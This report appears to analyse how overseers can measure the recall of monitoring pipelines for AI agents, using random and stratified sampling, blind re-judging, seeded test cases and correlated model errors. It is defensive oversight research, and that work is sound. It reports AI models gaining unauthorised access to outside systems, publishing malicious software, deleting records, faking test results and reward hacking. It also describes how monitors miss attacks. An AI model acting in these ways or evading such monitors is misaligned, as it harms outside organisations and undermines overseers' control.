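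Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a filter works. One older model in the study classified 76% of the warnings correctly by dismissing all of them, including every real bug. An overseer needs to know both the share of false alarms a filter removes and the share of real faults it keeps.

Using the filter to reorder the flags is safer than using it to delete any. Reviewers would still read the 130 most suspicious items first, but could spend their remaining 170 reviews on some of the 949 flags ranked lower. About ten of those 949 are faults, a rate of 1%, which is low but still 50 times the rate in unflagged work.

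The filter's written explanations can also save time. At Tencent, they cut the average time to check a warning from about ten minutes to three. With the same saving, the hours for 300 reviews would cover 1,000, almost all the flagged work, provided that reviewers still checked the work instead of accepting the explanation.

### Faults that were never flagged

None of these methods can reveal a fault that the monitor did not flag. The Tencent filters, for example, can only process warnings the scanner has raised.

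Gulati and Wunder's formula for the errors left after review shows what is missing. If reviewers read a share m of all items and find a share R of all faults, then

fault rate in the unread work = b × (1 − R) / (1 − m).

In the first invented week, reading the top 300 flags finds 60 of the 100 faults and leaves a fault rate of 0.04% in the unread work. In the second week, which has 1,000 faults, it also finds 60, but these are only 6% of the total, and the fault rate in the unread work is 0.94%, more than 20 times as high. The overseer knows m and the number of faults found, but cannot work out b or R without knowing the total number of faults.

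Trends in the number of faults found in flagged work are ambiguous. If reviewers find 80 faults one month and 40 the next, the agents may have improved, or the monitor may have started missing more faults. Retraining the monitor on the reviewers' verdicts would not show which explanation is right, because those verdicts cover only work that the monitor had already flagged.

Facebook (2019) noted that people sometimes see harmful posts mainly because nobody detected or reported them, so it measures how common violating content is across the whole platform. Tax authorities need a similar measure. Black and colleagues built their models on audits of randomly chosen taxpayers because the returns the tax authority picks out as suspicious do not represent the rest.

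## Sampling the work the monitor passes

People who sample the work the monitor passed will usually find no faults. In the first invented week, a random sample of 300 unflagged items has a 94% chance of containing none, so the overseer needs to know what they can conclude from a clean sample.

### What a clean sample proves

Surgeons faced the same question as endoscopic surgery spread and some of them reported long series of operations without a death or a complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a run without disasters does not make a disaster impossible. They recommended a formula, which they credited to Hanley. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is 3/n.

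The formula takes a few lines to derive. If a share p of the pile is faulty, a randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − p, and n such items are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If reviewers check 300 unflagged items and find no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 1%. The unflagged pile has 98,921 items, so it could still contain about 980 faulty ones. The true number in the first week is 20, but the same sample result would not rule out the 920 faulty items that the monitor missed in the second week.

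This limit covers only faults that reviewers recognise. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was before applying the 3/n rule. If reviewers recognise half of the faults in the work they check, 300 clean reviews are compatible with a fault rate of 2%.

The limit is also a poor estimate of the actual rate. After 30 clean reviews it is 9.5%, which is higher than the 7.4% precision of the flagged pile. An overseer who used it as an estimate would move reviewers from flagged to unflagged work based on a sample in which reviewers found nothing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations like this one. It recommends starting from a prior, a probability distribution representing what is already known about the rate,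 and updating it with the sample.

When reviewers find no faults in a sample, the estimate of hidden faults depends heavily on the prior. After 300 clean reviews, two standard priors meant to represent ignorance give estimates of about 330 and 160 hidden faults. If reviewers had earlier found three faults in 14,800 items under the same conditions, a prior based on that record would give an estimate of about 20.

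### Which failures a random sample can find

By the same formula, reviewers have to read about 3/p items for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

| Faulty items in the unflagged pile | Fault rate | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance with 300 reviews | Chance with 30 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% | 14,800 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 99 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 26% | 3% |
| 920 | 0.93% | 320 | 94% | 24% |
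| 4,946 | 5% | 59 | Almost 100% | 79% |

Finding one of the 20 faults in the first row would take the whole budget for 49 weeks. (If reviewers drew every item from a single week's pile, about 13,800 reviews would be enough, because they would never draw the same item twice.) In those 49 weeks, reviewers could instead catch about 2,900 faults by reading the top 300 flags each week.

The last row shows a different kind of failure. Suppose agents often report that they ran a test when they did not, and the monitor has no instruction to look for this. If 5% of items have this fault, about 60 random reviews, a fifth of one week's budget, will probably expose it even if nobody suspected it beforehand. Random sampling is therefore good at finding common failures that the monitor misses, but almost useless for finding a handful of rare ones.

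Thirty reviews a week add up to 390 in a quarter, and if all are clean, the upper limit falls to 0.8%. But the overseer can only combine weeks in which the agents, the work and the monitor stayed much the same. Anthropic changed the model behind one of its monitors between April and August 2026, and a clean sample from before such a change is weak evidence about the monitor after it.

If reviewers find one fault among 300 items, the direct estimate is about 330 faults in the pile. In the first week this would be far too high. The estimates are right on average, because most samples contain no faults and so give an estimate of zero, but a single sample can be badly off. At 90% confidence, one fault in 300 is compatible with anything from about 17 to about 1,560 faults in the pile. The fault itself may be more informative than the estimate, because reviewers can work out why the monitor missed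 it and search for others like it.

### Sampling by monitor score

Unflagged items that came close to being flagged are more likely to be faulty than the rest. In stratified sampling, the overseer divides the unflagged items into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose the 4,921 unflagged items with the highest suspicion scores contain 12 of the 20 missed faults, and the other 94,000 contain eight. With 150 reviews in each group, reviewers have about a 32% chance of finding at least one fault, compared with 6% if they draw all 300 at random from the unflagged items as a whole.

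The sample now has far more suspicious items than the pile does, so its fault rate is too high. An overseer who applied that rate to the whole pile would estimate 125 faults on average instead of 20. To correct for this, the overseer estimates each group separately and adds up the results:

estimated faults = sum over groups of (items in the group × faults found ÷ items read).

Reviewers read one in 33 of the high-scoring items, so each fault they find there counts as about 33 faults. Each fault they find among the low-scoring items counts as about 627. The total of these counts averages 20.

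Each sampled item counts as one divided by its chance of selection. This works for any sampling method that gives every item a known chance above zero, including methods that change the chances during the review. Li and Kanoulas (2020), in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, used an adaptive method of this kind, with an unbiased estimator, to estimate how many relevant documents remained unread in a search.

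Stratifying by score helps reviewers catch faults more than it helps them estimate how many there are. In the example, the weighted estimate has a standard deviation of about 74 faults, compared with 81 for a simple random sample. The split that minimizes the standard deviation, with 66 reviews for the high-scoring group and 234 for the low-scoring one, only reduces it to 64. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 94,000 low-scoring items, where one more or one fewer fault in the sample changes the estimate by hundreds.

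The low-scoring group is also where any type of fault the monitor cannot detect would end up. Even if reviewers check 150 items from this group and find no faults, it could still contain about 1,860. An overseer who stops sampling the group cannot estimate what it contains, because weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of selection.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers sample discarded material for the same reason. In a lawsuit, one side may have to search a large collection of documents and hand over those relevant to the other side's requests. Software often helps sort the documents, a process called technology-assisted review. In an elusion test, people read a random sample of the discarded documents. The share that turns out to be relevant is called elusion, and it corresponds to the residual fault rate of unflagged work.

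The law firm Sidley describes such a test in a patent case about a cooling fan worn around the neck. The parties disagreed about whether the plaintiff had handed over enough of its emails. An order that both sides accepted required the plaintiff to redo part of its search and carry out elusion testing. The sample had to include documents that matched no search term and documents that the plaintiff's reviewers had read and rejected.

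An overseer of AI agents could likewise sample flagged items that a second filter or a reviewer cleared, as well as unflagged work. In Anthropic's pipeline, the first stage flagged the two incidents in which a model deleted large numbers of jobs, but they were lost later, so a sample of only unflagged work could not have included either.

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. In the invented week, two percentage points of the unflagged pile is almost 2,000 items, about 100 times the number of faults in that pile. The two-point margin assumes the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant. If all 2,399 reviews found no faults, the 3/n rule would give a much tighter limit of 0.125%, or about 124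 faulty items, but the reviews would take eight weeks' worth of audit time.

A monitor can miss most faults even when its elusion rate is very low. If it flagged 80 faults and missed 124, it would have caught only 39% of them, even if almost 99.9% of the unflagged work were sound. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of grossly exaggerating how accurately samples can estimate recall, by quoting the sample's margin of error as if it also applied to the recall estimate.

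Specialists disagree about whether an elusion test is enough on its own. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, published by ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, explains that random samples of a whole collection become burdensome when relevant documents are rare, which is one reason lawyers increasingly prefer to test the discard pile. But ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that this test alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted. In the invented week, a second person would therefore check some of the flagged items that reviewers had judged faulty.

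### Comprehension audits

Sampling is also central to the comprehension audits of staff that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026. An auditor studies a contribution and then questions the staff responsible for it in a meeting like a thesis defence. The staff get short notice and may use AI tools to find and display the work, but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the contribution, at least one of them has to show adequate understanding.

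A contribution can pass, pass with conditions or fail. If it fails, the developer must pause the release of every system that depends on it until the staff fix the problem. A team that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything.

At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, and they would fit into three months. Reaching the same chance takes 44 audits at a failure rate of 10% and 90 at 5%. Seventeen is enough because Bodkin and colleagues are looking for a widespread loss of understanding. Seventeen passes in a row would be strong evidence against a failure rate of 25%, but still compatible with one of 16%.

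If auditors chose every case because of warning signs, a rise in failures could mean that staff understood less or that the auditors had become better at choosing. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want some audits to be random, or stratified across teams, and reported separately from the rest. Under their proposal, auditors may drop a case they chose themselves if the written evidence looks reassuring, but they must complete every random one, because dropping the reassuring cases from the random group would make understanding look worse than it was.

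Seventeen audits are too few to show anything but large changes in the failure rate. Even if the rate stayed at 25%, two failures in one quarter and six in the next would not be surprising. Bodkin and colleagues accept that following trends takes a larger budget, and at low failure rates they would rely on warning signs to find problems early. Nobody has yet tried the audits in practice.

### Why a second model may miss the same faults

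A second AI model, such as OpenAI's model reviewer, can also read unflagged work, but it helps only if it catches faults that the monitor misses. Suppose each model misses 20 out of 100 faults. If their misses are unrelated, the second model catches about 16 of the 20 faults that the monitor passed, leaving about 4 that both miss. If they miss the same faults, it catches none of the 20.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI code review is often close to the second case. A reviewer from the same model family as the author, with no separate specification to check against, can only compare the code with itself, so two such models together miss almost as much as one alone.

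There is good evidence that models from different companies share errors too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how much each pair agreed beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Among pairs of similarly accurate models from different developers, the more accurate pairs made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, AI judges marking written answers without an answer key gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for differences in accuracy. These results are correlations, and the similarity scores come only from multiple-choice tests.

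In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across over 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models again shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

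More recent studies suggest that adding models does not solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine together gave about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas those of equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been wrong.

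Kohli's correlation shows what sharing errors could cost an overseer. If two models each miss a share m of faults, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then

share of faults that both miss = m² + φ × m × (1 − m).

With m at 20% and φ at 0.39, about 10% of faults get past both models. Out of 100 faults, the monitor passes 20, and the second model catches about ten of those, rather than the 16 it would catch if the models' misses were uncorrelated. The correlation could be higher or lower for agents' work, which is very different from Kohli's test.

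The pattern extends to other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and that a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

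Using a different model for a second review can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model's skill as a reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song also could not verify some of the records of the same-model reviews.

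It is unknown how often a monitor and a second model miss the same faults in real agents' work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) explains that public code reviews can't answer this question because they rarely show which model wrote or reviewed the code and don't include a list of its true defects.

Until someone measures this, people should read some unflagged work chosen at random, not by the monitor or another model. An AI model asked to choose which passed items deserve a second look will tend to overlook the faults it cannot recognise. A random draw gives those faults the same chance of reaching a person as any others.

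### Anthropic's transcript searches

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic found the incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, using AI agents to speed up the search.

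That search missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed set. Random sampling can fail in the same way, because reviewers can only draw items that are on the overseer's list. An overseer has to check that the list is complete before trusting a clean sample.

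Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. The result is reassuring but depends on Claude's judgement. In a test on the three July incidents, Anthropic's new offline monitors missed one.

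Random sampling would have been an impractical way to find the four incidents, which involved seven runs in all. If each run is one transcript, people would have had to read about a third of the 481 million transcripts for a 95% chance of finding even one of the seven. Anthropic could search for the incidents because it knew what evidence they would leave. A targeted search is much more efficient than random reading for finding rare failures that leave a recognisable trace, but a random sample is more useful for finding common failures that nobody has thought to search for.

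### When the harm cannot be undone

Anthropic found the incidents only after the harm had occurred, so even a perfect audit of the transcripts afterwards could not have prevented it. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and had used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 had downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

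The main objection to relying on samples of finished work is that a few bad decisions can do unacceptable harm before anyone can correct the system. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls such settings high-stakes. In a low-stakes setting, a few decisions matter little, and people care only about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than they need to collect new data and retrain it.

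Random sampling suits the first setting. If 5% of items have the same fault, reviewing 30 a week gives a 79% chance of finding it in the first week and a 95% chance within two. By then, as many as 10,000 faulty items may have passed, but the developer can look for and repair them and change the monitor.

If the passed work contains a single catastrophic item, 300 random reviews have a 0.3% chance of including it, and doubling the budget raises this only to 0.6%. Even if a reviewer draws the item, the agent has already acted, so the speed of the harm matters as much as its size. A faulty change to training code, for example, may be low-stakes until a developer trains a model with it.

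One reply is that serious failures may follow milder ones, which are more common and easier to find in a sample. The incidents give this some support, since Anthropic attributes them to biased reasoning and recklessness, and had described milder forms of both in earlier reports on its models. But its checks before release did not reveal that the models could behave this badly. Sampling more work might have produced further examples of the mild behaviour without showing how severe it could become.

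For irreversible actions, a developer needs protection that works before or during the action. Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, and reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour. People can also approve certain actions in advance, such as deleting data or publishing software outside the company. These approvals use the same scarce hours as audits, but they can still prevent the harm.

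## Testing the monitor itself

Reading the monitor's output is a slow way to learn how good the monitor is. If reviewers spend a whole week's budget on unflagged work and find nothing, the monitor in the invented example could still be catching anything from 8% to 100% of faults. An overseer can learn more by testing the monitor directly. The overseer can have a person judge a sample of items again without seeing the monitor's verdicts, have a person check whether the monitor's stated reasons support its verdicts, or plant test cases and count how many reach the end of the pipeline.

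### Judging the same work blind

In blind re-judging, the overseer randomly samples flagged and unflagged items, mixes them and removes every trace of the monitor's verdicts. A reviewer decides whether each item is faulty before anyone compares the reviewer's verdicts with the monitor's. The monitor's verdicts are hidden because a reviewer who knew that the monitor had passed an item might read it less carefully and agree too easily.

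Each blind judgement requires a full review. At Tencent, a filter's written explanations cut the time to check a warning from about ten minutes to three, but a blind reviewer can't use such explanations. Blind reviews also catch fewer faults, because the overseer draws the items at random instead of starting with the most suspicious. In the first invented week, blind reviews of 300 items (100 flagged and 200 unflagged) would find about seven faults, while reviewing the top 300 flags would find 60.

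The reviewer also has to read flagged and passed items equally carefully. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks better than it is when doctors confirm positive results with a superior method and negative results with a different one. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 had the definitive X-ray examination. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. An overseer would create the same problem by having people review the flagged items and an AI model review the rest.

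### Why checking only flags makes recall look perfect

Unflagged items need some checking, even though nearly all of them are sound, because reviewers who check only flagged work never record a missed fault. In either invented week, reading every flag would turn up 80 faults, all caught by the monitor, so its recall on the checked items would be 100%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with a hypothetical cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Seventy-five of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three-quarters of the patients with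 abnormal scans have a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of those with normal scans, so the count leaves out most of the cancers the scan missed.

A correction published by Begg and Greenes in 1983 assumes that unchecked patients have cancer at the same rate as checked patients with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, so about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have it. One in eight biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which implies about 50 cases among the 400 patients with normal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a corrected recall of 57%.

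For a monitor, let F and U be the numbers of flagged and unflagged items, and let p and q be the shares of faulty items that reviewers find in random samples of each. Then

corrected recall = (F × p) / (F × p + U × q).

Suppose reviewers in the second invented week find seven faults in 100 flagged items and two in 200 unflagged ones. The uncorrected recall is seven out of nine, or 78%. With the correction, the estimates are 76 faults in the flagged pile and 989 in the unflagged pile, which gives a recall of 7%, close to the true 8%. The uncorrected false-positive rate is 32%, because flagged items make up a third of the sample but only 1% of the work. The correction lowers it to 1%.

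The correction works only if the choice of items to check depends on nothing except the monitor's verdict. A random draw from each pile meets this condition, but picking unflagged items because they look odd does not. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values, the medical term for figures such as precision, are unbiased if the decision to check depends only on the test result. An overseer who reads a random sample of flags can therefore trust the precision estimated from it, even without checking any unflagged work. The correction also has a version for several screening tests, which *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends to three, and a developer with more than one monitor could use it.

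Even after the correction, information about missed faults is scarce. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding two missed cancers instead of five would raise the corrected recall from 57% to 77%. Finding one would raise it to 87%, and finding none to 100%. Corrected recall is even less stable in the invented weeks. The table assumes that reviewers find seven faults in 100 flagged items.

| Faults found in 200 unflagged items | Corrected recall | Chance in the first week (true recall 80%) | Chance in the second week (true recall 8%) |
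|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96% | 15% |
| 1 | 13% | 4% | 29% |
| 2 | 7% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 3 or more | 5% or less | Almost 0% | 29% |

The overseer's first-week estimate cannot be near the true 80%. It will almost certainly be 100%, and otherwise it will be 13% or less.

A cervical cancer study discussed by Cronin and Vickers has the same weakness. It found no missed cases and reported a corrected recall of 100%, but one missed case would have reduced that to 70%. A heart disease study with 32 missed cases had a much steadier recall of 65%, which would have moved by only three percentage points if the number of missed cases had been 25 or 40. To find 32 missed faults in the second invented week, reviewers would have to read about 3,400 unflagged items, which would take more than 11 weeks.

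### Checking the monitor's reasons

Checking a monitor's reasons takes less time than judging an item from scratch, because the reviewer can go straight to the evidence the monitor cites. Suppose the monitor flags a code change for disabling a security test. The reviewer can open the file and see whether the test is disabled. If the change is faulty for a different reason, the flag was correct by luck, and the monitor may miss the next fault of that kind.

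This check is much less useful for unflagged work. When a monitor reports finding nothing wrong, the reviewer has no particular evidence to look up and would have to read the whole item to find out whether the monitor missed something. That takes as much time as judging the item blind.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had analysed a number of its monitors' reasoning traces and believed they were "reasonably faithful" and did not omit things the monitors had detected. It did not say how many traces it had analysed or what standard it had applied. In the same assessment, Anthropic expressed little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning fully and accurately shows how the model reaches an answer, and it cited studies in which models omitted important information that reflected badly on them. The reason a monitor gives can therefore be true without being what led to its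 verdict.

An overseer can test whether the problem a monitor cites is what led it to flag an item by removing that problem and running the monitor again. If the monitor still flags the item, something else contributed to the verdict. Anthropic used a similar technique on agents after its cybersecurity incidents, editing the evidence in a transcript and rerunning the model from that point to see whether its actions changed. The overseer only has to make a small edit and compare the verdicts, although this may take several runs if the monitor's verdicts vary.

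### How precise a seeded test is

With seeded cases, the overseer doesn't have to search for rare faults, because every case contains one. If a monitor with a true recall of r is tested on n independent cases, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n).

At a recall of 80%, 100 cases give a margin of about 8 percentage points and 300 cases give about 4.5.

An overseer learns far less about recall from random reviews than from the same number of seeded cases. Suppose the overseer knows that the work flagged in the first week contains 80 faults. If the overseer finds no faults in 300 random reviews of unflagged work, the monitor could still have missed about 980. If the monitor instead catches 240 of 300 seeded cases, its recall is probably between 75.5% and 84.5%. The total number of faults would then be between 95 and 106, so the monitor would have missed between 15 and 26.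 The true number missed is 20. This calculation is only valid if the monitor catches real faults as often as seeded ones.

The margin is also correct only if the cases are independent. An overseer might make 300 cases by writing ten and producing 30 variants of each. If the monitor catches either all the variants of a case or none, the 300 cases give only as much information as ten, and the margin grows to about 25 points.

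Most of the human time goes into writing the cases and confirming that each one contains the intended fault, and scoring takes almost none. The most detailed published indication of the time needed comes from METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, which took one METR employee three weeks. At 40 hours a week and 20 minutes a review, that is enough time for 360 reviews, more than the weekly budget in the invented example. But an overseer can reuse seeded cases by running them again after a change to the monitor or a filter. If a case that surfaced before no longer does, the change may have made the monitoring worse.

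Seeded cases also take up reviewers' time if they reach a person. Suppose the overseer adds 100 of them to the first week's work and the monitor scores them like real faults. About 53 would be among the top 300 flags, and the ordinary flags they displaced would have contained about seven real faults. Software could instead remove the seeded cases just before they reach the reviewers, which would take none of the reviewers' time but would leave the reviewers untested. Either way, the developer has to make sure nobody builds on a seeded fault.

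### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic tested its prompt-and-output monitor on several sets of transcripts, comparing the version it used in April 2026 with the earlier one that did not reason in writing. SHADE-Arena and Minimal-LinuxBench are tests in which an agent secretly tries to complete a harmful side task while doing its main task.

| Test set | Earlier version | April version |
|---|---|---|
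| Strategies from medium-effort attacks by METR's tester | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| The most successful human attack strategy | About 0% | About 0% |
| Attacks written by a model | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Internal transcripts of recklessness or security risks | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| SHADE-Arena, agent with extended reasoning | 94% | 97% |
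| Minimal-LinuxBench, successful side tasks | 70% | 93% |

The results vary too much for a single recall figure to describe the monitor. Anthropic believes that recall is high against most kinds of misbehaviour, but that certain strategies could make it very low if a model knew about them. Results can differ even between similar tests. The earlier version of the monitor flagged 94% of attempts on SHADE-Arena but only 70% of successful attempts on Minimal-LinuxBench. Anthropic thinks Minimal-LinuxBench is closer to its internal use, so an overseer who had run only SHADE-Arena would have been too confident.

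Some of these sets are also very small. The April version flagged one fewer of the seven internal transcripts than the earlier version, which could easily be chance. Flagging five of seven is compatible with a recall anywhere from 29% to 96%. The April version did better on the attacks by METR's tester, perhaps partly because the tester had developed them mostly against the earlier version.

The table covers only the first stage of the pipeline. To test the second stage, Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day of traffic, and four surfaced. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, so the share of serious cases that never reach a researcher could be more than two-thirds or close to zero. If 40 out of 50 had surfaced, the range would have been 66% to 90%.

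Anthropic did not run a similar test on the second stage for its output-only monitor. It also did no end-to-end testing with transcripts designed to get past the pipeline.

Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours checking Claude models' scoring by hand. They chose some of the transcripts without using the models' scores, so they could have found problems that the scoring models had overlooked. They found few important misses and no warning signs of deliberate score tampering.

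Anthropic does not give the number of transcripts or report whether the researchers could see the scores as they read. Suppose they spent 40 hours reading 240 transcripts, at ten minutes each, and chose 80 of them at random. Even if all 80 were clean, up to 3.8% of the rest could still have had a missed problem. Reading on this scale can rule out widespread failures to report problems, but not occasional ones.

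A detection rate can also refer to types of fault instead of individual cases. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on known reward hacks (ways for a model to earn a high score without doing the task properly), it counted a hack as detected if the monitor flagged it often enough to rate as a severe issue. About 90% of the hacks met this standard, but that is not the chance of catching a fault that occurs once. The measure suits training, where the same hack may occur many times. A monitor that flags only a fifth of the cases of one hack still has an 89% chance of flagging at least one case out of ten.

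### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of offline monitoring from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published. Its criticism of Anthropic is that the company reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks survive the later filters and reach a person. Anthropic's five inserted transcripts are a small step towards that second figure. GovAI recommends that companies:

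- report the share of model output they monitor in each type of deployment;
- report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review;
- report the share of those that reviewers then escalate;
- report how long it takes to detect an attack;
- make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they might face.

The second recommendation is the most important for judging a pipeline, because testing each stage separately doesn't show how many cases get through all of them. Suppose the monitor flags 80 of 100 seeded cases, and the filter, tested separately on the same 100, keeps 80. If both stages lose the same 20 cases, 80 reach a person, but if they lose entirely different ones, only 60 do. The overseer can find the actual number by sending the cases through both stages and counting those that reach a person.

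The first and third recommendations provide the rest of the calculation. Suppose 64 of the 100 cases reach a person, reviewers escalate 90% of those, and the monitor reads 90% of the agents' work. If faults are no more common in the unread work, the chance that the company escalates a real fault is 0.9 × 0.64 × 0.9, or about 52%. A company that published only the monitor's result would report 80%. The same cases can provide the fourth figure if the company records when each one entered the pipeline and when a person opened it.

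A seeded case tests only the parts of the pipeline it passes through. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found in a test that Anthropic's monitoring did not cover some kinds of agent traffic. A transcript placed directly in the monitor's queue can't reveal such a gap. To find one, a tester has to have an agent carry out a harmless version of the fault in the developer's real systems and check whether the monitor receives the record.

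### Faults that nobody thought to seed

A seeded test measures how well a monitor catches the kinds of faults that the test's designers thought of. This limitation could explain the second invented week. Suppose 100 of that week's 1,000 faults are of familiar kinds, and the monitor catches 80 of them. The other 900 are of a kind that nobody has thought of, and the monitor catches none. With 300 seeded cases of the familiar kinds, the overseer would measure a recall of about 80% in both weeks, with the same margin of 4.5 points, but the monitor's true recall in the second week is 8%. Adding more cases of the same kinds would narrow the margin but leave the estimate near 80%.

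Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents are a real example of a gap in testing. Its tests before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. The company has since added such tests but thinks other gaps probably remain.

Developers can build test cases from real incidents, which include details that test authors might not have imagined. Anthropic tested several safeguards on the three incidents it disclosed in July. Claude Fable 5's classifiers for cybersecurity misuse would have blocked all three. The classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two, and Anthropic's new offline monitors also caught two. Catching two of three is compatible with a recall anywhere from 9% to 99%, but each miss gives the developer a specific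 failure to investigate. Developers can also use incidents at other companies. Anthropic built new tests from elements of such incidents, including the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Someone still has to discover an incident before it can become a test. Incidents also lose value as tests once developers have used them to improve the monitor, because the monitor may then catch those cases without getting better at catching similar ones. To guard against a comparable problem when training its models, Anthropic keeps its main audits and monitoring separate from the smaller tests it uses to develop a fix, and trains on a third set of data. An overseer could likewise reserve some seeded cases that nobody may use to adjust the monitor.

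Different test writers can also think of different faults. In METR's test of Anthropic's monitor, the April version caught 14 of the 15 groups of model-written attacks but only 7.5 of the human tester's ten strategies. The monitor would have looked better if only models had written the cases. The tester also found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic did not know about, although Anthropic considers none of them as severe as the ones it already knew about. That suggests its staff had anticipated the worst problems, at least among those that one person could find in three weeks.

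Outside assessments take up staff time at both the developer and the evaluation organisation. Charnock and colleagues say a developer may need to vet evaluators, provide them with company devices and supervised workspaces, and escort them to sensitive systems. They expect the burden to be heavier for evaluation organisations, because few are qualified to do this work. METR and Redwood spent six days on site at OpenAI when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. Their staff could not read all the evidence in that time and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues still recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because developers' systems change quickly.

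The recall measured on a varied test set depends on the mix of faults in it. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of seeded sabotage and 65% of seeded cases in which an agent faked a test result. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a recall of 80%. If nine in ten real faults are faked results and the rest are sabotage, recall on real work is 68%. An overseer should therefore report recall for each kind of fault and, for an overall figure, weight the results by how common each kind is in the agents' work.

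Neither real incidents nor varied authors can guarantee that the test set includes every kind of fault. Randomly sampling unflagged work complements the test set because it can find faults nobody imagined in advance. In the second week, 300 random reviews would probably find at least one missed fault, almost certainly of the unknown kind, which accounts for 900 of the 920 missed faults. One example would not be enough to estimate reliably how many there are, but the overseer could base seeded cases on it and measure how often the monitor misses that kind of fault.

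## When the human reviewer is wrong

A fault that reaches a person can still get through. Reviewer recall is the share of faulty items that a reviewer recognises as faulty when shown them, and it multiplies with the recall of every earlier stage. If the monitor flags 80% of faults, a filter keeps 80% of those and a reviewer recognises 70% of what arrives, then

share of faults caught = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448, or about 45%.

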